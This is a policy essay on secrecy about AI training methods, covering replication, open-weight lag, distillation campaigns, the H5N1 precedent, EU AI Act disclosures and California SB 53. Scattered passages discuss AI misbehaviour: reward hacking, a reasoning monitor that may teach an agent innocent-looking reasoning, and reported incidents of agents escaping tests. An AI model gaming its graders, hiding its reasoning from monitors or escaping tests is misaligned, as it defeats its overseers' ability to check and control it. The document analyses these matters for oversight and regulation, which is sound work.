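- Another group analysed biases in the R1-Zero method and trained a model with about 7 billion parameters, which scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. That was the best result among open copies of R1-Zero at the time.

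The university projects were small compared with R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 79.8% on AIME. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10^24 operations, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. The projects showed that modest teams could make the method work, but they did not produce a model comparable to R1.

Many claimed improvements also failed when checked. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested seven families of models that other groups had made by applying more reinforcement learning to a small model derived from R1. One family, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on mathematics tests, but the retest found no statistically significant one. Two others improved much more on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 one, a sign of overfitting to the older exam. Only one, DeepscaleR, improved robustly across the tests. The paper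 concluded that the field still lacked reliable and scalable training recipes. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications, found that the best design for the algorithm and rewards remained underexplored even though DeepSeek had published its own design.

In spring 2025, then, a published method was not yet enough for others to reproduce the capability. That gap is a poor safeguard now, because by 2026 several open-weight developers were publishing recipes for much larger runs, and AI agents had begun to do some of the work of reproducing methods.

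*RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, with an auditor checking the results. The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 cases. Where the original researchers had released no code, they succeeded in 13 of 132, or about 10%, against 22% for the rest. Runs cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed success. The agents reported 128 successes, so anyone using them would need to check the output. The papers described far smaller projects than training a leading agent, and the test included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Still, the results suggest that withholding code hinders copying, but that a failed attempt now costs very little.

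### How much delay secrecy buys

The lag between closed models and open-weight ones gives a rough idea of the delay. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody controls who uses it. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on hacking for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack against a corporate network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

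Epoch AI put the lag in general capability at an average of four months since January 2026. In October, it put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

The models behind these figures can now do economically valuable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for such work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

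A lag of this kind measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' present position. Defenders need the second number to know how much time they have left, and it requires a forecast. AISI says that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 was already out in August. If Epoch counts from its release, the open-weight model that was best at hacking in October was still at the level of early 2026, before that jump.

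The lag also reflects unequal resources, so it does not measure the effect of secrecy alone. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need time to train a model, perhaps three months in Epoch's illustration. If the lag is four months, secrecy would account for about one of them. This estimate is crude, partly because a follower can sometimes apply a new method to a model it already has, but it suggests that one company's secrecy delays a well-funded rival by weeks or a few months, not years.

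The delay might be longer if every developer withheld its methods. The followers in these measurements learn from one another's published recipes, so the lag was measured while only some companies were secretive. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field is meant to address this situation. Chinese developers would have to agree to a field-wide rule, and open releases are a large part of how they compete.

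Most criminals won't train a model if they can download one. AISI found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests on open-weight models. Cost was not much of an obstacle either. A long run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading models within a year.

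Withholding a method helps against people like these only if the method would make a downloadable model more capable than it was at release. The security tasks that Xiaomi released did this for a small open model, at least on the company's own test. Delaying the spread of such material by a few months could be worthwhile if defenders use the stronger closed models to find and patch flaws in that time. AISI describes the lag as a window of this kind.

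### Copying through a model's outputs

A rival can also learn from a finished model without knowing how its developer trained it. The rival sends the model many tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This method, called distillation, is supervised fine-tuning with another company's model as the teacher. For an agent, the recorded answers include the sequence of actions. The rival doesn't need the original graders or reward settings, because the teacher's behavior already reflects them.

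In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. According to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, aimed at agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, and DeepSeek had more than 150,000, on reasoning. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has a similar complaint about one actor who allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times.

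These accusations come from companies with an interest in the matter. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate, widely used technique, which developers apply to their own models to make smaller ones. Lichtenberg (2026) places the case in a long debate about the line between fraud and industry practice.

Distillation works well enough that keeping training methods secret offers less protection. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 55.5% on AIME, while the researchers above reached 43.3% by applying the published R1-Zero method to a model of similar size. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different projects, but R1's outputs were probably more useful to a small team than its published method. Distilling R1 also takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI estimates that it would take around 4 billion tokens and thinks MiniMax may have collected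 100 billion from Claude.

Distillation also has limits. The smallest model trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% on AIME. Distilled models may do well on particular tests but less well in general. Nathan Lambert, cited by Epoch, thinks that reasoning across many environments typically requires developers to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it.

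Hacking may be one of the skills that are harder to copy. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from one of the three companies that Anthropic accused. The Decoder reports that it set a record among open-weight models but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation might transfer hacking skill poorly because a model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few to learn from.

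Keeping training methods secret does not help close this route. Developers can close it at least partly by controlling access, which includes checking who holds an account, watching for unusual volumes of requests, and keeping the most capable models for selected customers. Anthropic had terms of service and regional restrictions, but the campaigns apparently got around both for a while.

### What withholding costs

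Outsiders lose research material when developers keep methods private. DeepSeek's remark about reward hacking in trained graders reached safety researchers because DeepSeek included it in a published method. The retests of R1's successors, which corrected claims that had looked impressive, were possible because the models were available. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, also needs a model's weights.

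Shevlane and Dafoe's partial reply is to circulate sensitive knowledge within the scientific community but keep it from the public. That would preserve some of the research, but somebody would have to decide who belongs to the community. If the developer decides, a critic at a small university is unlikely to be among the first included. Delayed publication avoids this selection problem, but the research then arrives after the model it concerns is already in use.

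Withholding methods also lets companies make claims that nobody can check. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge this problem, since openness gives outsiders some view of projects inside laboratories. The reply is that a reviewer can confirm most safety claims confidentially, without anyone publishing the method. This works only for companies that agree to the review, and a company that keeps its method private for commercial reasons may worry that the reviewer will leak it.

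Secrecy may also concentrate power. If only a few firms know how to train the best agents, they can set prices and choose their customers, and governments have to rely on them for expertise. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to benefit further from using their own best models in research, which could widen their lead in the next few years.

Defenders of secrecy can answer that computing power matters more than training methods in deciding who competes at the frontier, and Epoch's analysis supports them. But this answer weakens the safety argument for secrecy. If a shortage of computing power keeps out honest newcomers, it also keeps out most attackers, so withholding methods adds little protection. The two sides disagree mainly about smaller projects, in which a team improves a downloadable model on modest hardware. Published methods would help a university and a criminal group with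 such projects in much the same way.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

People usually propose a compromise in which developers publish their findings but restrict access to their methods. This has a precedent in biology. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

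In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent body that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish both papers with some details removed. The board was worried about bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Selected scientists would receive the full information, as National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals and withhold the data. The idea was an important warning because scientists had not known whether this was possible.

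The plan lasted less than four months. In February 2012 the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting, which advised full publication. They then revised their papers. On 29 and 30 March the NSABB read the new versions, questioned the researchers and heard a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further clarification. The US health secretary agreed on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

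NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not seem to enable near-term misuse, because the mutations they described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New information from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance of the virus in birds and other animals. The board also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health at a time when it needed their cooperation against influenza.

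The board also had no working way to carry out its first plan. It called for a "feasible, secure mechanism" for giving sensitive findings to people with a legitimate need to know, and noted that many of the difficulties were legal. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* mentions export controls as a further complication. Without such a mechanism, redaction would probably have kept the removed parts from health officials in the countries where the virus was circulating.

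The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted the benefits, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and the laboratory mutations might not be the ones that would arise in nature. They agreed with the majority about the missing mechanism.

This reversal gives only limited support to open publication. The board was judging revised papers, and the majority still insisted that Fouchier's leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne.

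The bird-flu case differs from AI in several ways, some of which weaken the case for withholding and some of which strengthen it. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and a board with no stake in their work asked them to withhold some details. An AI developer usually makes that decision itself, with a commercial interest in secrecy and nobody involved arguing for publication. On the other hand, health officials could have used the specific mutations to decide which viruses to watch, while few defenders have a comparable use for an agent's reward settings. A skilled laboratory might also have got most of what it needed from the bird-flu papers, whereas someone with a training recipe still needs computing power and a suitable model. They can also do without the recipe by downloading a finished agent or copying one from its outputs.

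Withheld details ought to be easier to share in AI than they were in the bird-flu case. The people who needed the bird-flu details worked for many governments, and there was no channel for reaching them. Those who need to see how a company trained its agent are mostly regulators and a few specialist reviewers, who can have legal powers or sign agreements in advance. The NSABB also complained that it was judging finished manuscripts, when somebody should have raised the risks much earlier in the research. AI developers face the same timing problem. By the time anyone debates whether to publish a set of hacking environments, the company has already built them and its staff know how they work.

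## European Union: what goes to the regulator, to other firms and to the public

The European Union's AI Act, which has applied in stages since 2024, requires companies to document how they trained a model. It divides that information among the regulator, the firms that build products on the model, and the public. This provides a way to give training details to selected people while keeping them from everyone else, which the American biosecurity board lacked for the bird-flu details in 2012. The rules cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere.

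The regulator is the AI Office. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it alone can enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI models. National authorities supervise most of the products that other firms build on those models.

### Article 53 and its annexes

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform downstream providers, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Annex XI lists what belongs in the technical documentation, and Annex XII lists what downstream providers should receive.

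Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties under Article 55, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If Larch, the imaginary software-repair agent, took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and its maker sold it in Europe, the maker would have both sets of duties.

A provider can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The drafters state that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Two of its chapters cover training methods: the Transparency Chapter, for all general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security Chapter, for systemic-risk models.

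### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) provides a form that companies can fill in to cover both documentation duties. Two of its items concern the training process. The first is a general description of the main steps, with a recommended length of 400 words, covering the techniques, the key design choices and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. The second is an explanation, in about 200 words, of how and why the developer made those choices.

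The sample answer for the first item, about 80 words long, describes a model that starts from random numbers, learns to predict the next word in one pass over a large body of text, and then makes ten passes over a set of human preferences. This is a fair outline of how developers made chatbots before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became central, but it includes no environments or graders. A provider that followed the sample closely could describe how Larch was trained on text and human preferences and leave out the reinforcement learning that made it an agent.

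The wording of the item goes further than the sample, however. Because it asks what the model optimises for, a careful answer has to describe what the graders reward. For Larch, it could read:

> Larch was trained first on text prediction, then on human preferences, including refusals, and then by reinforcement learning in simulated software projects, office programs and web searches. About 5% of tasks reproduced known security flaws. Programs scored the repair and security tasks, and a second model scored the rest. A monitor that read Larch's written reasoning cut the reward to zero when it found cheating.

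That answer is 62 words long, shorter than the sample. It gives an evaluator two good reasons to run extra tests, since Larch has practised on security flaws and may have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning. It contains no code, tasks or settings that an attacker could use. The 200-word item could explain why the company let the monitor read the reasoning, perhaps because a monitor that saw only the finished code had missed copied answers. A vague answer also seems to satisfy the item, and this is a bigger obstacle to a useful answer than the recommended length.

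#### Who receives it

The company writes these 600 words before it places the model on the market and gives them to the AI Office only on request, so it might never send them to anyone. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can cover only the items that the AI Office strictly needs at that time.

National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office. They would ask mainly to check a high-risk system, such as a medical or hiring tool, that one company has built on another company's model. They may have little need to do so soon, because the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

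Downstream providers receive neither training item. Companies should give them other parts of the form without being asked, including the intended uses, the general architecture, and the types and sources of the training data. A firm that builds a product on Larch would learn that the training data included web pages and private datasets, but not that the training included exercises on security flaws.

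If the firm asks for more information, signatories have promised to supply what a downstream provider needs to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days and subject to trade secrets. This probably doesn't cover Larch's learning rate, but it should cover whether a grader read Larch's reasoning if the firm plans to supervise Larch by reading that reasoning.

Signatories must also update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. An investigator could use this record to find out the conditions under which a particular version was trained, although the two training items have no field for errors found afterwards.

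The record may be incomplete if several companies trained the model. A company that modifies another firm's model and becomes the provider of the result documents only its own modification, though the form has a field for the original model's name. If Larch's maker had started from another firm's base model, the AI Office would need both firms' files to follow the whole training process.

### The Model Report

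Signatories with a systemic-risk model assess its risks before it goes on the market and send the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter requires the report to give a high-level account of how the company developed the model, including its training method. This account is roughly level 2 disclosure, with some of level 3.

Other parts of the report are more sensitive. Under Measure 7.3, the company describes the techniques it plans to use over the next six months. Under Measure 7.5, it reports advances that change the wider risk, such as new training techniques or new scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves as a developer adds computing power or data. If Larch's maker found that the model's hacking score rose by a predictable amount each time the company doubled the number of security tasks, and planned two more doublings by spring, both the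 finding and the plan would belong in the report.

The company delivers the report without redactions unless national security law requires them (Measure 7.7). It publishes only a summary, without the sensitive parts, and only where that helps assess or reduce systemic risk (Measure 10.2). The AI Office could therefore read about Larch's planned doublings while the public learned only that the company expects its agents to improve. California's SB 53 also has a redaction rule, but it covers the documents developers publish.

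The national security exception could matter particularly for agents trained to hack. A government that treated such training as a defence secret could forbid a company to describe it to a foreign regulator, which would leave the AI Office without information about the kind of training that concerns it most.

Signatories also write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how they manage risk across all their models. It includes estimates of when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. These estimates, which would also interest competitors, can be date ranges or probabilities, according to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

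| Information about Larch | Regulator | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps and what Larch optimises for (400 words) | AI Office on request; national authorities through it | Not included | Only if the company chooses |
| Reasons for design choices (200 words) | AI Office on request; national authorities through it | Not included | Only if the company chooses |
| Types and sources of training data | AI Office on request; national authorities through it | Included | Separate summary of training content |
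| Model Report, with plans for the next six months | AI Office, without a request and without redactions | Public summary only | Summary without sensitive parts |
| Source code and weights | Commission, if it decides to evaluate the model | Not included | Not included |

The Model Report contains what Bostrom calls idea hazards but few data hazards, because it is a high-level account without environments or grader code.

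### What the public receives

Every provider has to publish a summary of its training content, using the Commission's template. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), describes the summary as an overview of the data that lists the main collections and explains the other sources. One purpose is to help copyright holders exercise their rights.

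A novelist could learn from Larch's summary whether the company had used a collection containing her books. The summary would reveal little about how Larch was trained to be an agent, because it covers the training data, not the methods. Compliance with even this narrow duty has been poor so far. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers have published only sketchy information about their data, or none.

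The Transparency Chapter encourages companies to consider publishing the rest of their documentation, in whole or in part, but does not require it.

#### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from two of the four duties in Article 53, the documentation for the AI Office and the information for downstream providers. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. To qualify, a provider has to release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. The provider also has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but doesn't have to publish the training method.

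The exemption makes sense for a firm that wants to build on the model, since it can download and test the model itself. It makes less sense for anyone who wants to know how the model was trained. Weights don't directly show whether a grader read the model's reasoning, so a small open developer can permanently release a model without recording that for anyone. Some developers voluntarily publish far more than the law requires, as Xiaomi did.

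An open-source model loses the exemption if it is classified as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of systemic-risk models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe and secure. Whether a model falls in this category depends heavily on the computing threshold. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 40% of the threshold, so an open model trained at that scale would fall below it. A small model that learned hacking from a stronger model's outputs could also fall below it.

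The experts who chaired the drafting also worried about the opposite error, that the threshold would cover too many models. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission, in the statement that opens the chapter, to update the threshold and consider measures of capability. Such measures would address both problems, but they are harder to apply before a developer finishes training.

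### Article 78 and the limits of confidentiality

Anyone who receives information from the Model Documentation Form must keep it confidential, particularly trade secrets and intellectual property, and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. These duties come from Article 78 of the Act, which also covers what companies send under the Safety and Security Chapter.

The regulator can obtain much more information than either document contains. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), when the Commission evaluates a model itself, it can demand access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators test. Outside experts whom the Commission appoints must keep the same information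 confidential.

It is less clear whether this includes training environments. The regulation covers the elements of the model that an evaluation needs, and a company might argue that an environment is not part of the finished model. The AI Office could also ask for them under Article 91, which covers any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That could plausibly include a sample of what Larch's graders received. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples, and asking for those would be modest compared with asking for the weights.

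Confidentiality has exceptions once the Commission opens a case that could end in a fine. The accused company has a right to defend itself and therefore to see the evidence, which may include documents from other firms. If the Commission accuses a competitor of Larch's maker and relies on a document about Larch, the competitor receives a copy with the business secrets blacked out. A limited number of the competitor's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the entire file unredacted.

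These outsiders must not pass anything on to their client or use it for another purpose, and they can't be the client's employees. If one of them joins the client or another company in the same market during the investigation or within three years of its end, both have to tell the Commission. This safeguard relies partly on honour, because an expert who has read how Larch trained cannot forget it. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document altogether.

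The Commission can also require companies to justify their secrecy by identifying each secret, explaining why it is one, and supplying a redacted version with a short description of every removed passage. If they don't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also release material over a company's objection if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. Descriptions of the redactions would have helped readers of Anthropic's risk report, who couldn't tell whether the missing text mattered, but under the EU rules they are available only in proceedings and the public has no right to them.

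### The first requests for information

The Commission gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Published accounts disagree about when it first used them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, gives 29 August.

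The later date cannot be right for the first requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The same day, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman confirming that more than 30 companies had received requests. Mätzler's date fits, since the 24th was the Monday of that week. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published over the following weekend, which may be the source of the later date.

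#### Whether companies had to reply

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The Mondaq article says a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it sends a wrong or misleading reply. But the article connects this optional kind of request to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75, not to models.

The European Commission's *Article 91*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, states that a model provider "shall supply the information requested", so no request is optional. Virkkunen had already said that requests for information "will become mandatory" from August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In October the German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), reported from an interview with her that Chinese companies had also received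 binding requests.

Model providers therefore had to reply. "Simple" may refer to the first step in a gradual procedure. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

#### What the Commission asked, and whom

The requests fell into two groups. In October Virkkunen told Polish journalists that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq and Euractiv had put the copyright and training data group alone at more than 30. The Commission's own figure, more than 30 for both groups together, fits her account better.

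The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

The safety questions covered how companies protect a model from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work. The copyright group had either not published the summary of training content or not answered informal questions.

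Borak's spokesman said part of the requests concerned how companies train their models. Virkkunen's fuller account indicates that this meant the training data. None of the published accounts mentions a question about reinforcement learning, environments or graders. The AI Office may have asked about these in a part of the requests that nobody has described, but its public priorities in August were model security and authors' rights.

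#### What followed

The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in November, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests, asking how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved.

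Virkkunen explained this second round by saying that although the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report. The agents were in internal tests at the time, and several of the Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. Under the Safety and Security Chapter, however, signatories also manage risk during development. If the Act does not cover such tests, the AI Office would have a weaker basis for asking about the training of unreleased models, where some of the most worrying behaviour has appeared.

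The Commission is also preparing to examine models itself. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Virkkunen told ECO that investigations were a possible next step.

### Fines and other penalties

The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Larch's maker has a turnover of €2 billion and gives the AI Office a misleading description of its graders, it could be fined up to €60 million. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its annual turnover.

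The fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. It generally has five years from the infringement to act. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court proceedings. The long period is useful because facts about training may surface long after a model's release, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's errors did.

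A large company could accept a €60 million fine if it valued its training method more. Losing the European market would be harder to absorb. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and in urgent cases it can keep one off the market before opening formal proceedings. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single penalty.

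### Short answers and unknown errors

These penalties do little if vague answers are lawful. For example, the Act requires providers to document the energy used to train a model, but the Code's form lets a company enter "N/A" if it lacks critical information from its computing supplier. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code therefore seemed to require less than the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that its role was only to decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and the Ombudswoman asked it for more clarity.

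A thin description of training could leave the same gap under Annex XI. A provider might write that it "post-trained the model with reinforcement learning to improve performance on agentic tasks" and consider the item complete. The AI Office can ask a follow-up question, but it has to know what to ask. A good question would be, "In what share of reinforcement learning episodes did any grader receive the model's reasoning, and how did you check?" Asking how the provider checked matters because a company that never looked could answer "none" in good faith, as OpenAI might have done before it searched its old runs.

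Such facts are more likely to appear in the Model Report, where signatories describe how they have assessed and reduced the risks. A company that supervises Larch by reading its reasoning would have trouble defending that safeguard without explaining how training had affected the reasoning.

The AI Office also runs a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An engineer who knew that a grader had read Larch's reasoning could report this without copying any code.

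When the AI Office launched its whistleblower tool, the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet cover reports about the AI Act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that confidentiality was the main safeguard in the meantime. The chairs of the Safety and Security Chapter had also asked for clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. This matters to staff who work on training, because much of what they know about it is a trade secret.

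Downstream providers have their own complaints channel, but it is not anonymous. A firm that builds on Larch can use it to report that documentation is missing or that the company has ignored its questions, but can't easily dispute the accuracy of a training description it never receives.

### Staffing and the risk of a leak

According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The chairs of the Safety and Security Chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit and 200 overall for implementing the Act. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

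If about 10 companies have the most advanced models, 40 people is four per company. Each group of four would have to follow several model releases a year, read the Model Reports, handle incident reports and prepare evaluations, and some of the 40 presumably have other work. Four capable people could read a 600-word description of training in a few minutes, but they could not audit a collection of environments like Xiaomi's 7,000 released tasks. If the AI Office demanded such a collection from every company, most of the material would probably go unread.

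The chairs also thought that the AI Office was slow to notice new developments because its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and nobody was assigned to follow frontier AI. They proposed a foresight unit. The same concern applies to the form, whose sample answer describes an older way of training. Replacing the sample with one about agents would take the AI Office very little work and might improve the answers it gets.

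The AI Office is also a target for theft because it is small and might hold several companies' plans for the next six months, whereas a break-in at one company would expose only that company's plans. Article 78 requires adequate protection but cannot guarantee it. Stolen Model Reports would save a strong rival some weeks or months, and the plans would lose much of their value within the year. The theft of training environments for hacking would be far worse.

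The AI Office can reduce this danger by not keeping the most dangerous material. The implementing regulation allows internal access to a model, so evaluators can work on the provider's systems without taking away the weights or code. They could treat graders and environments the same way, reading a sample on the company's premises and taking away only their notes on whether the company's description was accurate. The office's 40 safety staff would also have less to guard and read.

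## California and other US states: publication duties, redactions and trade secrets

Two California laws affect what developers disclose about training. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk from the largest models and requires safety documents, some public and some confidential. AB 2013 requires developers of almost any size to publish a summary of their training data. Neither law gives the state a file like the one the EU's AI Office can read. xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, and the outcome could affect how much any state can make developers disclose.

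### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

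Operations spent on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards SB 53's threshold. Larch took 3 × 10^25 operations, so its maker has systemic-risk duties in Europe but no duties under SB 53. Suppose the company then trains Larch 2, using 9 × 10^25 operations on text and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the company over the threshold and makes it a frontier developer. Its annual revenue of about €2 billion makes it a large frontier developer.

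As in the EU, a dangerous agent can stay below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may later pose catastrophic risks that might require another law. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions.

### What developers publish

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased weights from theft. Another topic is the risk from using models inside the company, including that a model gets around its overseers. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

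Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, and the report's contents depend on the developer's size.

| Developer | Contents of the transparency report |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Its website; a way for people to contact it; the model's release date; supported languages; kinds of output; intended uses; general restrictions on use |
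| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments; their results; how far outside evaluators took part; other steps taken under the framework |

None of these eleven items describes how the developer trained the model. The EU's Model Report includes a high-level account of the training method, but Larch 2's maker could publish a complete California report without mentioning reinforcement learning. A system card that contains the listed items is enough to comply. The legislature encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

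Training can still matter to the report indirectly, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Suppose Larch 2's maker writes that the risk is low because staff monitor the agent's written reasoning. If the company knows that graders read that reasoning during training and doesn't disclose it, the statement may well be misleading. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which could protect a company that had never checked whether graders read the reasoning. That defence has weakened since Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their own accidents, because a developer can no longer easily claim that it had no reason to check.

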